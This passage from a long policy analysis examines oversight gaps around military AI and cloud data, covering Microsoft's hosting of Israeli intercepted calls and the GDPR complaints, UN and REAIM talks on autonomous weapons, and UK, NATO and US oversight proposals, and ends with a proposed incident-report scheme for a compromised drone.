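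Microsoft would probably struggle to argue that this was national security work and so outside EU law. In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment on data transfers to the United States, the EU Court of Justice said that the treaty clause reserving national security to each state applies only to EU member states. A court could distinguish that case because it concerned commercial transfers, but the EU court did not suggest that a foreign army would get the exemption available to a Dutch one.

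The hardest question for the complainants is what the GDPR requires of a processor. A processor must follow the customer's documented instructions, keep the data secure, keep records and cooperate with regulators. It does not have to search a customer's files for unlawful material. If it believes an instruction breaks EU data protection law, it must tell the customer at once, but telling Unit 8200 that its surveillance might be illegal would not have achieved much.

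The complainants would have a stronger case if they could show that Microsoft acted as a controller, because a controller needs its own lawful basis for holding the calls. Reports that Microsoft engineers worked daily with Unit 8200 on a customised system help a little, but the European guidelines allow a processor to choose technical details such as hardware and software. The complainants would need evidence that Microsoft also helped decide whose calls to keep, for how long, or for what purpose. The published documents do not seem to show that.

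In December 2025 the commission told AFP that the complaint was "currently under assessment" (*Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data*, 2025). A year later, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*, it was waiting for Microsoft to answer questions about a complaint over Al Munasseq, the app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. The Al Munasseq complaint may be the ICCL's, which also covers the permit system. The commission does not appear to have published a decision on the phone calls.

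A decision could take years. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited* concerned one person's request in August 2020 to see their own data, and ended in September 2025. The commission took almost seven years to fine the company behind Tinder €11 million (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Companies have paid barely €20 million of roughly €4.5 billion in Irish fines because a court must confirm each one first (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026). An order to stop processing would matter more to the complainants than a fine, but the recordings have left Europe, so there may be no processing left to stop.

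On 7 December 2026, Eko and a Dutch group, The Rights Forum, turned to the Dutch regulator instead. They say leaked Microsoft technical logs, reviewed by Amnesty International's Security Lab, show servers in the Dutch town of Middenmeer running security and login functions for Al Munasseq. The app requires some permit holders to prove their return to the West Bank with a selfie that records their location. Microsoft told Anadolu that it would answer regulators' questions and that it does not monitor customers' workloads "for data protection reasons". The Israeli unit that runs the app says it complies with Israel's privacy rules.

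### What each overseer could see and stop

| Overseer | What it could see | What it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Bills, storage volumes and its own staff's messages | Its own services, within weeks | It could not check its terms against the files, and it earned money from the contract |
| Irish regulator | Little before the complaints; afterwards, whatever it can require Microsoft to produce | Processing by Microsoft in Europe | It acts slowly, and the data left before anyone complained |
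| Israeli military and ministries | The recordings, the searches and the resulting strikes | The collection itself and any use of it | They wanted the archive |

The Israeli authorities had by far the most knowledge and power. According to +972, the justice ministry raised objections in 2022, but these were about the legal risks to Israel. Its lawyers warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was drafting a similar law. Officials also feared that foreign courts could force a cloud company to hand over data. The project went ahead despite these warnings, which correctly predicted trouble. The published reports do not show any Israeli official asking whether the army should keep the calls of people it did not suspect.

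The Dutch government seems to have known the least, even though most of the data was stored in the Netherlands. Common Dreams reports that the foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, when pressed by a member of parliament, said he would "request further investigation" and that prosecutors could act on serious signs of a crime.

Microsoft acted fastest, but only after learning from journalists what its customer was doing. Like Anthropic, which could not see what military users asked Claude, Microsoft had set a limit on use that it could not monitor. In practice, such terms mainly give a company grounds to withdraw its service once someone else exposes a breach. Reading every customer's files would catch more breaches, but hospitals and governments could no longer trust the cloud with confidential records.

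Microsoft also had a financial incentive not to scrutinize the partnership closely. According to internal documents from 2023, it was expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. By mid-2025 investors and employees were pressing for more scrutiny, and 60 shareholders had asked for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse AI.

### Whether withdrawing the service helped

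Microsoft's withdrawal need not have shrunk the archive, because Unit 8200 could store it elsewhere. Sources told +972 that the army's own servers could not hold that much, but 11,500 terabytes fit on 575 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, or about 1,700 with two spare copies, and a state can buy those. One source said that buying servers would have been much cheaper than renting from Microsoft. Transcribing and searching the calls takes far more computing power than storing them, so losing the AI services may have hurt the unit more than losing the storage, though a rival cloud company could supply both.

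Oversight of the data was already very weak, and it probably got worse. While the recordings were in Europe, a regulator could in principle have ordered Microsoft to stop handling them, and Microsoft's employees could leak what they knew. European regulators have no such power over data in Israel. If the data went to another American company, that company's terms now apply, and its staff can presumably see no more than Microsoft's could. Microsoft's withdrawal is easier to defend as a refusal to take part than as a way to supervise the army. It also showed other customers that Microsoft will sometimes enforce its terms, which may deter some from breaking them and lead others to hide their purposes better.

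Better coordination could have preserved some evidence. The GDPR lets a national regulator take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, so the Dutch authority could have tried to order Microsoft to keep its records of the account, such as storage volumes, transfers and support requests. Those records would have helped establish what Microsoft did, and nobody would have had to listen to a call. Freezing the recordings would have been much harder, because Israel would probably have claimed state immunity for its intelligence files. If the ICCL is right about when the transfer began, the regulator would have had about a day to act.

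## The United Nations: separate talks on weapons, military AI and cyber security

Once Unit 8200's recordings left Europe, European regulators could no longer reach them. International rules could cover some of what national authorities cannot. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade, but they discuss weapons, other military AI, cyber security and civilian AI in separate forums, with different members and decision-making procedures. Governments also meet outside the UN at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

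| Forum | Subject | Who takes part | How it decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons, Geneva | Lethal autonomous weapons | The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with observers | Consensus | Agreed elements of an instrument in September 2026; new mandate for 2027–28 |
| General Assembly exchanges on military AI | Military AI, mainly other than lethal autonomous weapons | All UN members | The exchanges are informal; the Assembly can vote on resolutions | A 2025 decision to hold exchanges in 2026 |
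| Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies | States' conduct in cyberspace | All UN members | Consensus | The July 2025 report that created it |
| Scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | Civilian AI only | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the dialogue | The panel assesses evidence; neither body makes binding rules | The Assembly set up both in August 2025 |
| REAIM summits | Military AI of all kinds | Governments, companies, researchers and civil groups | Each government chooses whether to endorse the text | 35 of 85 countries endorsed the February 2026 text |

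The General Assembly set some of these boundaries deliberately. It asked states for their views on military AI with a focus on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, which it left to the Geneva group. The Assembly's exchanges on military AI are therefore the natural UN forum for discussing decision-support systems. The Assembly also limited the scientific panel and the dialogue to non-military AI.

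The Global Mechanism replaces a cyber working group that finished in July 2025. IISD, a research institute, reports that the working group created the Mechanism by consensus. According to Digital Watch, the Mechanism was due to hold an organisational session by March 2026. CADE's *OEWG 2021-2025 adopts its Final Report* summarises the working group's report, which covers threats, norms of state behaviour, international law, confidence-building and help for states with less expertise.

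REAIM has the broadest military agenda, but its texts are not binding and support for them has fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the 2024 text. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the 2026 text from A Coruña, Spain.

### What the weapons group agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. In 2023 its parties gave the expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to work out what an agreement would contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

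The definition of the weapons took up much of the discussion. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes the arguments in 2025. A few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on the word "lethal". Most others wanted to drop it because it might exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Both disputes were about how many existing weapons a future agreement would affect.

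The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, according to an automatic UN transcript, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The border drone with a switchable autonomous mode would therefore seem to count even when its commander leaves that mode off. A weapon that searches an area for any tank also counts, but one that attacks a particular formation chosen by officers probably does not.

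In den Bosch presented the report to the convention's parties the following week, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the agreed elements also cover the law of war, human judgment and control, ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and accountability.

States interpreted this agreement differently. Turkey said that "must" in the text only restates a state's existing obligations, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria wanted such a treaty and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the report does not fully reflect the group's progress but is a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

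The group has paid little attention to the infrastructure a weapon depends on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft from December, asks states to reduce bias in data sets, test weapons in realistic simulations, review significant modifications and investigate incidents. It also asks for a way to deactivate a weapon in time, which may require a working communications link. But it does not mention cyber security, communications links or data centres, and neither did the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, when he outlined the final report. The omission is odd because in 2019 the group adopted a principle that states acquiring such weapons should consider protection against hacking and false data.

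### What the review conference decided

The convention's parties hold a review conference about every five years, and the November 2026 conference had to decide what the group would do next. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks. A protocol would bind the states that joined it.

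The conference ended a day late, on 21 November, without agreeing to a treaty mandate. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the group has two years to "elaborate an international instrument", and states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents who weakened the text.

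Many more states want to go further. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 in favour of a treaty, but JURIST describes the same states as supporting one or being open to negotiating it, which is a weaker commitment.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group can now draft an agreement and leave the argument over its legal force until later. But any of the 128 parties can still insist in 2028 that the text be voluntary, or block it. The mandate also remains limited to lethal autonomous weapons, so it is unlikely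 to produce rules for software like Maven.

### Targeting software in a hospital's data centre

An army might use a commercial data centre to run software that suggests targets, while the same centre stores patient records for several hospitals. The law of war permits this, subject to the duty to take feasible precautions. A government that wanted a clearer international rule could raise the question in any of the five forums, but would get only part of an answer in each.

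In the weapons group, other delegates could reply that the software is outside the group's mandate because a person approves each attack. The group would have more to discuss if the same servers also chose targets for autonomous drones. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components", which could include the servers. States would then have to consider a legal review and a way to switch the system off. But the draft's protections cover civilians near the drones' targets, while the danger to the hospitals' patients is that an enemy will bomb the data centre.

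An ICRC (2026) proposal from outside the agreed text would help them a little. It would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature". A tank qualifies, but a commercial data centre becomes a military objective only through its use. An autonomous weapon could therefore not attack the shared building, whatever the army was running there. An enemy could still fire a missile at coordinates that people had chosen, as the United States did in Minab.

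The General Assembly's exchanges fit the question better, since delegates can discuss both targeting software and where an army runs it. They could suggest that armed forces keep such software off servers that hospitals need. But the exchanges are informal, and even an Assembly resolution would only be a recommendation. The diplomats who attend mostly work on disarmament, and few would know how their health ministry chooses a cloud provider.

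The hospitals' records would be the main concern in the Global Mechanism. UN members have already endorsed voluntary norms that states should protect their own critical infrastructure from cyber threats and should not intentionally damage other states' infrastructure by cyber means. But the second norm covers only conduct that breaches international law, so its effect in a war depends on whether the army's software makes the data centre a lawful target. The cyber talks have avoided that subject. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, reports that the chair removed previously agreed language on international law from the 2025 report, along with a reference to a Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. Neither norm would cover a drone attack like those in the Gulf.

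The scientific panel could study how many hospitals depend on the same few cloud companies and what happens to patients when a data centre fails. It could not properly study the military tenant, which may be the main reason an enemy would attack. Its report could therefore give hospitals sound advice on floods and power cuts but leave out the greatest danger to this building.

REAIM has no such restriction, and cloud companies can take part. Governments there could promise to house targeting software separately, or to tell a data centre's civilian customers that the building has military users. The second promise would be hard to keep, because telling customers could reveal the location to an enemy. Neither promise would be legally binding, and because the United States and China have not joined the latest text, the largest military users of AI might not be covered.

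### How far states link military AI with data and cyber policy

Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (UNIDIR, 2026) gives some idea of whether governments see these connections, though it is not a poll. It summarises five regional consultations held in 2025 with governments, companies, researchers and civil groups to prepare for the A Coruña summit. Afina found that participants "consistently" raised the convergence of AI with cyber and other technologies, the security of supply chains, and the problems of dual-use technology. They also saw unequal access to data, infrastructure and expertise as a lasting influence on how states judge the risks and what they can do about them.

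Participants therefore connect the subjects when they describe risks, but there is less evidence that their governments have connected the policies. States reported progress on AI strategies, defence frameworks, procurement and legal review, and some described good practices in coordination between institutions. But Afina's main conclusions concern putting principles into practice, working with industry, building capacity and trust, and REAIM's future, not joint rules with data or cyber officials. People who attend consultations on responsible military AI are also likely to be more interested in such links than the average defence ministry official.

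The Latin American consultation covered policing, border security and organised crime as well as the armed forces, because the region's security problems span all these areas. A strict division between military and civilian AI may make even less sense for governments there than for the owner of a shared data centre.

### Reasons for keeping the talks apart

Separate forums let states send people who know the subject. A lawyer who can explain when a weapon is indiscriminate may know nothing about software vulnerabilities, and the weapons group has needed legal, military and technical experts for its own topic alone. After about a decade of earlier discussion, the group took another 30 days of formal meetings over three years to agree on a set of elements for one kind of weapon. Adding rules on cloud contracts and hospital backups would probably have slowed the talks even more.

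Keeping the talks separate also limits how much one state can block. In a combined negotiation under the consensus rule, its objection to a weapons treaty could hold up everything else. The danger is real. Reaching Critical Will reports that the convention's annual meeting in November 2025 went ahead only in a shortened format, lasting 31 minutes with no general debate. The civilian panel might never have been created if states had first had to agree on whether it could examine their armed forces.

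These are good reasons for negotiating a weapons treaty separately, but weaker reasons for keeping apart forums that only exchange views. Having a cyber expert brief the weapons group, or an army lawyer brief the Global Mechanism, would not give any state an extra veto.

### Choice of forum and small delegations

With several forums available, governments can favour the one whose rules suit them. Russia told the convention's parties that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be "counterproductive". It also wants the expert group to remain a place for discussion, and can keep it that way because the group works by consensus. Supporters of a treaty have reason to move the talks elsewhere. They can win votes in the General Assembly, and they could also negotiate outside the UN, as other governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the states that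 make the most advanced weapons might then not join the treaty.

A government can take opposite positions in different forums. According to Global Partners Digital, Russia and Iran pushed for a new binding treaty in the cyber talks. Yet Russia sees no need for new restrictions on autonomous weapons. In a single negotiation, other states could more easily have asked Russia why existing law is enough for autonomous weapons but not for cyber security.

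For small states, the first difficulty is attending the talks. Every UN member has a mission in New York, but some have none in Geneva, where the weapons group meets. Bruun and colleagues note that this is part of the General Assembly's appeal, and 96 states took part in two days of consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. More than 60 UN members have not joined the convention. They can observe the Geneva talks, but the parties can make decisions without their consent.

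The meetings also take up a lot of time. In 2026 the weapons group met for ten days, the review conference was due to last five and the REAIM summit lasted two. Those 17 days exclude preparatory meetings, the military AI exchanges, the cyber sessions and the civilian dialogue. A foreign ministry's only disarmament official could perhaps attend most of these, but would have little time left to ask the health ministry or the cyber agency what they needed.

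There is little direct evidence of how separate talks affect small states. Afina reports large differences in capacity but does not measure the burden of having several forums. Digital Watch reports that many delegations at the cyber talks thanked a fellowship for women in cyber diplomacy, and that Australia said women's share of the interventions had risen from about a third to 53%. This evidence concerns women rather than small states, but it suggests that money and training can change who speaks. Merging forums might help less than paying for delegates, because a combined meeting would save air fares but still require someone who understood weapons law and someone who understood networks.

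## Proposals for joint oversight and the case against them

A government can make its own offices share information without a UN treaty. UNIDIR, two of its researchers, Britain, NATO and the US Congress have produced rules or proposals that would connect some of the people a military AI system depends on. Most of these documents deal with who should talk to whom and are less clear about who could stop a system.

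### UNIDIR's guidelines and its work on industry

Few national AI strategies had a section on defence in October 2024, when UNIDIR published its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*. The guidelines propose that a working group from several agencies write the strategy after consulting bodies such as the cyber agency and the intelligence services. A lead agency would then coordinate the work. A central body, either inside one ministry or made up of representatives from several agencies, would manage joint projects and monitor progress. An oversight body would review the results, and audits would provide evidence for investigations after an incident.

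The guidelines are the broadest of the five proposals, covering data, cyber threats, critical infrastructure and emergency planning. They also recommend exercises and stress tests, which may be the cheapest useful step. For example, a drone squadron, the cyber agency and a data centre's managers could spend an afternoon simulating a failure of the main link, and might find that the backup runs through the same building.

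But the oversight body's powers concern the strategy, so it can check milestones and adjust the plan, which is different from having the power to ground a drone. The guidelines also let each state decide whom the coordinating body answers to, which may be the hardest question to settle.

Adoption of UNIDIR's draft guide is hard to measure because UNIDIR offered it for comment and did not mean it to be prescriptive, and because states may classify all or part of their strategies. Governments at the 2025 regional consultations reported progress on AI strategies, but this does not show that they followed the guide.

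A national strategy also has little power over a foreign supplier. UNIDIR is drafting a voluntary framework with the UN human rights office that is meant to influence companies directly. Before signing a contract, a cloud company that followed the framework might ask a military customer what it planned to store. The company could stop the work only by withdrawing its service, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200. Microsoft helped fund UNIDIR's technology programme in 2024, alongside nine governments. UNIDIR discloses this, and it is not evidence of bias, but the framework will be more credible if someone other than the suppliers and their military customers judges whether companies follow it.

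### Civilian data practices

*Bytes and Battles* (2024), by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, looks for civilian data practices that armed forces could borrow and describes 11, from collection to deletion. Afina also drafted UNIDIR's guidelines, so the two proposals are not independent. Data cleaning removes errors before anyone uses the data, while data hygiene keeps it accurate and relevant afterwards. The database entry for the naval base in Minab was presumably correct when first written, so the failure there was one of hygiene.

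Health care offers a useful model for testing military AI. Developers first test a medical AI system on a benchmark, a standard data set for measuring performance, and then on data from real patients. An army could do the same by comparing a targeting program's suggestions with what investigators later confirmed. Kane and Chaudhry found that nobody can do this for Maven's identifications in the Iran war.

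The defence ministry's data office would be the natural coordinator, working with intelligence agencies, mapmakers and suppliers. Each data set would carry a record of its source, date, labels and permitted uses. An expiry date on the data could give the office some power to stop a system. For instance, the drone's software might load a map more than 90 days old only if a named commander had approved it.

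Some civilian data practices don't transfer well to the military. A hospital patient can ask to see their records, but an army can't give enemy soldiers the same right. Deleting footage protects the people in it but may destroy evidence of an unlawful attack. Afina and Grand-Clément also say that limits on GDPR rights for defence purposes must be necessary and proportionate in each case. This requirement applies when a state restricts rights that the GDPR grants, but not to an army's own reconnaissance footage, which the regulation doesn't cover.

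The UN data initiatives that the two researchers examined did not focus on military AI, and governments are already trading battlefield data. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an agreement of 24 August that lets Britain train military AI on data from Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. This data is valuable because it comes from a real war, but it is also specific to that war's conditions. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks in early tests fell to 30% in snow. A British team would therefore need to know the season, terrain and sensor for each batch of Ukrainian footage.

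Agreements on sharing battlefield data should also set out what happens if one side discovers that a batch is mislabelled. Deleting the files would not remove what a model had already learned from them. The recipient would have to retrain or withdraw every model that had used the batch, and it could identify those models only if it had kept records from the start.

### Britain's rules for dependable AI

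Britain's defence ministry has gone further than most in writing rules for military AI. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, took effect in November 2024. It requires defence organisations that develop or use AI to appoint a responsible AI senior officer. Project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious to senior officials or ministers.

The main advantage of JSP 936 is that a named person answers for each organisation's AI. Suppliers and project teams pass test evidence and risk assessments to people who can withhold approval. The ministry's Defence Safety Authority can also halt unsafe activity. But all of these people ultimately report to the defence secretary. Because JSP 936 is internal policy, it cannot give new powers to the data protection authority or to an infrastructure regulator.

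There is little public evidence of how well the rules work. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify information that AI has generated. The report covers office work, so it is little help in judging how the ministry tests weapons such as drones, but it does suggest that the ministry would struggle to find every document affected by a faulty model. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises broader concerns about secrecy, dependence on contractors and weak safeguards.

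Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry uses AI. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, which makes oversight more important. A partnership with the United States, announced on 22 September, covers both military AI and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it could bring together the officials responsible for each. It could also deepen Britain's dependence on the United States, which already worries some British policymakers because they fear an American "kill switch".

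That fear has some basis, though a government can also cut off access by legal means. In June 2026, according to Just Security, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by removing access for everyone. A British officer could approve a system in full compliance with JSP 936 and still lose it because of a US government decision. Testing would not prevent this, but an approval could require a tested substitute from another supplier.

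### NATO standards and the 1.5% target

NATO's members face the same problem with more governments involved. The alliance adopted principles for responsible military AI in 2021 and created a Data and AI Review Board the following year to help put them into practice. NATO's technical standards are less visible but probably matter more from day to day. Two of them specify how to write a confidentiality label and attach it to data, so that one country's software can read another's restrictions. Federated Mission Networking, a framework that grew out of the war in Afghanistan, sets requirements for joining a shared military network.

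The information shared is mostly military, such as maps, sensor data and security labels. NATO cannot order a member to ground its own drone. The authority that runs a shared network can refuse to connect a system that doesn't meet the requirements, but this power is limited because the drone's owner can still fly it alone. Members agree to the standards by consensus and implement them at their own pace.

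Common standards make it easier to move data from one cloud provider to another, which would help if an attack disabled a data centre. But they don't ensure that the second provider has spare capacity or that its data centre is out of the enemy's range.

More money is available for civilian systems than before. At their 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO allies agreed to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence and up to 1.5% on related security by 2035. The related spending includes protecting critical infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, and supporting innovation and the defence industry. For a country with a GDP of €500 billion, 1.5% is €7.5 billion a year. A small part of that could pay for backup links, spare generators and staff at the cyber agency.

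But the target measures spending, and a government could meet it without anyone checking whether a military drone and a hospital depend on the same cable. Allies also have wide latitude to decide what counts. The money would do more for oversight if each ally had to list the civilian services its armed forces rely on and show which of them the spending had made safer.

### The US defence bill for 2027

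The most detailed of the five proposals comes from the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law in which Congress sets US defence policy. The Senate's version would apply to autonomous weapons and to military AI used in targeting, according to Just Security. Commanders and operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and end its use of force. Reviewers would sort systems into two tiers by risk to troops and civilians, each with a required level of human judgment. The Senate's version would also prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and the secretary of defence could not waive the ban.

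The House version is lighter and would mainly tell the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. But it would extend the directive to AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. The directive would then cover the border drone even if it carried no missiles.

Both chambers also want the Pentagon to collect reports of AI failures. The Senate's repository would include near misses, Arms Control Today reports. The House's programme would cover AI weaknesses from development to operation, including those that arise when people and machines work together, according to *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's alert on the House draft, notes that the draft provides for protected disclosures but leaves other details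 vague. Protection matters because the first person to notice a fault may be a junior operator or a contractor whose employer would lose money if the system were grounded.

Neither repository would necessarily have recorded the faulty entry for Minab, because a program that accurately displays an outdated label has not malfunctioned. Just Security finds that most of the Senate bills behind the proposal focus on technical failures and few require reports of civilian harm. The bills also do little about the pace of attacks, even though the Pentagon's AI chief said in a court declaration that Maven workflows using xAI's Grok had helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

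The defence secretary would coordinate almost everything under either version. The Senate draft gives some attention to data protection by requiring privacy impact assessments, as Rocco notes in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. Independent testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, which has already lost about half its staff. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

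The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would set up a separate scheme for civilian AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, would collect voluntary reports of AI flaws in consultation with the civilian cyber agency. If the Pentagon and a hospital used the same model, a flaw in it could be recorded by one programme but not the other. Congress could avoid this by requiring the two programmes to exchange technical details.

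The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text on 8 December, based on its own bill and the one the House passed on 22 July. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* had urged Congress to include strong safeguards. Negotiators can keep, change or drop provisions from either version, so the safeguards described above are only proposals. When the text appeared, both chambers still had to vote on it and the president had to sign it.

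The compromise does contain several narrower measures, listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). They include a trial of software that automatically checks the security of data in AI systems, a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem", stronger cybersecurity for weapons, and regional test hubs. All could help overseers, but each addresses one part of the problem.

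Passing a law would not be enough. LawAI, a legal research group, lists measures in the previous year's act, including a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing models, and security requirements for buying AI. The Pentagon has already missed several of its deadlines for AI governance and testing.

### Delay and blurred responsibility

Adding offices to a decision can slow it down. If five offices must each approve a change, and each has an independent 90% chance of answering on time, all five will answer on time only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). This concern led Hegseth to create his Barrier Removal Board.

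The calculation applies to approvals, but most coordination only requires sharing information. A cyber agency can warn a squadron about a flaw without voting on its next flight, and an infrastructure regulator can report a planned power cut without approving the mission. Joint approval makes sense for a few slow decisions, such as where to build a data centre for targeting software. For urgent decisions, a single commander should decide, and the other offices should be able to reach that commander quickly.

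Joint bodies can also make it harder to tell who is responsible. If five officials sign a form, each may assume that another checked the map. A small state that followed all of UNIDIR's guidelines would have a lead agency, a coordinating body, an oversight body and an emergency team, possibly staffed by the same few people. Working with allies makes the problem worse. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic point to differences in law and testing standards, and to the difficulty of assigning responsibility across national and organisational boundaries.

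This objection is sound against committees that decide collectively, but weaker when each office is accountable for one thing. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, one of those behind the Senate proposal, would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. A similar rule for data would require naming the person who certified the map. The commander would still be responsible for the attack, but could no longer be the only person blamed for an error in a database that someone else maintained.

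### Exposure, independence and overlap

Shared data is easier to steal. If, for illustration, each office that holds a full report has an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of five offices loses it is nearly 5%. An enemy could learn from a leaked report which drones are vulnerable and where they fly. Secrecy is also risky, because an unreported flaw stays open in every other copy of the software. The sensible answer is to share less with each office. A cyber agency, for example, needs the faulty code but does not need to know whom the drone was following.

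A less obvious risk is that regulators will lose their independence from the defence ministries they work with. A data protection authority whose staff hold security clearances may learn more about military surveillance but be unable to publish what it finds. It may also depend on the ministry for its evidence. The 1.5% target adds a financial motive, since a civilian agency may find it easier to get money for work it can describe as defence. The regulator could then appear to approve of a system it is not free to criticise.

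The regulator should keep its own budget, appoint its own staff, and be able to tell parliament that the ministry has withheld information, even if it cannot say what. These safeguards would reduce the pressure to cooperate during a war but not fully remove it, so regulators should probably receive information from joint bodies without joining them.

Some duplication may also be worth keeping, because separate overseers can catch each other's mistakes. Independent testers, for example, found serious vulnerabilities in weapons that their managers thought were secure. A merged body would cost less, but cutting its budget or persuading its leader could weaken all of the oversight at once.

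Overlapping oversight is useful only if the overseers have different evidence, since five reviewers who consult the same database may all miss the same error. Governments should therefore coordinate the facts that overseers receive and let each overseer reach its own conclusion.

### One report on a compromised drone

A single incident report could meet most of these objections if it had separate parts for different readers. Suppose an army flies the same model of camera drone as a civilian power company and stores its footage and maps in a commercial data centre. An intruder logs in with a stolen maintenance password, copies 40 hours of footage and changes the map so that a clinic appears as an arms depot. The drone accepts the false map because of a flaw in its software. A technician notices 31 hours after the intruder logged in.

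The army names one incident officer, who writes the report. Everyone receives the same short summary, and each overseer also receives the part of the report it needs for its work.

| Reader | What it sees | What stays hidden | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Report number, date, type of harm, whether the attack is continuing, a contact | Unit, place and mission | Ask questions |
| Defence inspector | Everything, including flights, orders, map versions and operators' screens | Nothing | Ground the drones and review any attacks during the 31 hours |
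| Cyber agency | The flaw, software version and traces of the intruder | Footage, targets and flight paths | Warn the manufacturer and civilian users |
| Data protection authority | Roughly how many people the footage shows, whether they live in the country, where the copies went | The footage itself, the flaw and the mission | Investigate civilian companies; advise the army on warning people |
| Infrastructure regulator | The data centre, exact login times, the password failure, other services at risk | The contents of military files | Order the data centre to fix its access controls |

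The squadron grounds the affected version as soon as the technician raises the alarm, and the grounding lasts until the inspector lifts it. If troops urgently need a drone, a named commander can override the grounding for one flight, using a map that someone has checked, and must record why. No other office has to approve flights, so the report adds no approvals to an urgent decision.

The incident officer sends the summary and the cyber agency's part within 24 hours, and the other parts within 72 hours. A fuller version follows within a month. The first two deadlines match the first two in the EU's NIS2 directive, so civilian offices could handle the report with their existing procedures.

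The benefits come from what each office does with its part. The cyber agency finds that the power company's drones have the same flaw and sends a warning. The infrastructure regulator finds that the stolen password also opened a hospital's storage, which the army could not have known. The data protection authority asks whether the footage shows people's homes. The inspector checks whether anyone attacked the clinic while the map was wrong.

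One body will sometimes need a fact that only the other can check. The regulator might want to know whether the drone's backup link ran through the same data centre, but it has no right to see a military network plan. It can ask the inspector, who answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, the two can arrange a second route without sharing the plan.

Details that are harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined. An exact time, the name of a data centre and a number of residents might together identify a town and therefore an operation. The summary therefore gives only the date, while the regulator gets the exact time and the data protection authority gets a rough number of residents. Only two or three cleared officials at the regulator would see the data centre's part, because it reveals that the building has a military customer. NATO's confidentiality labels could help, since software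 can use them to release each part only to the right reader.

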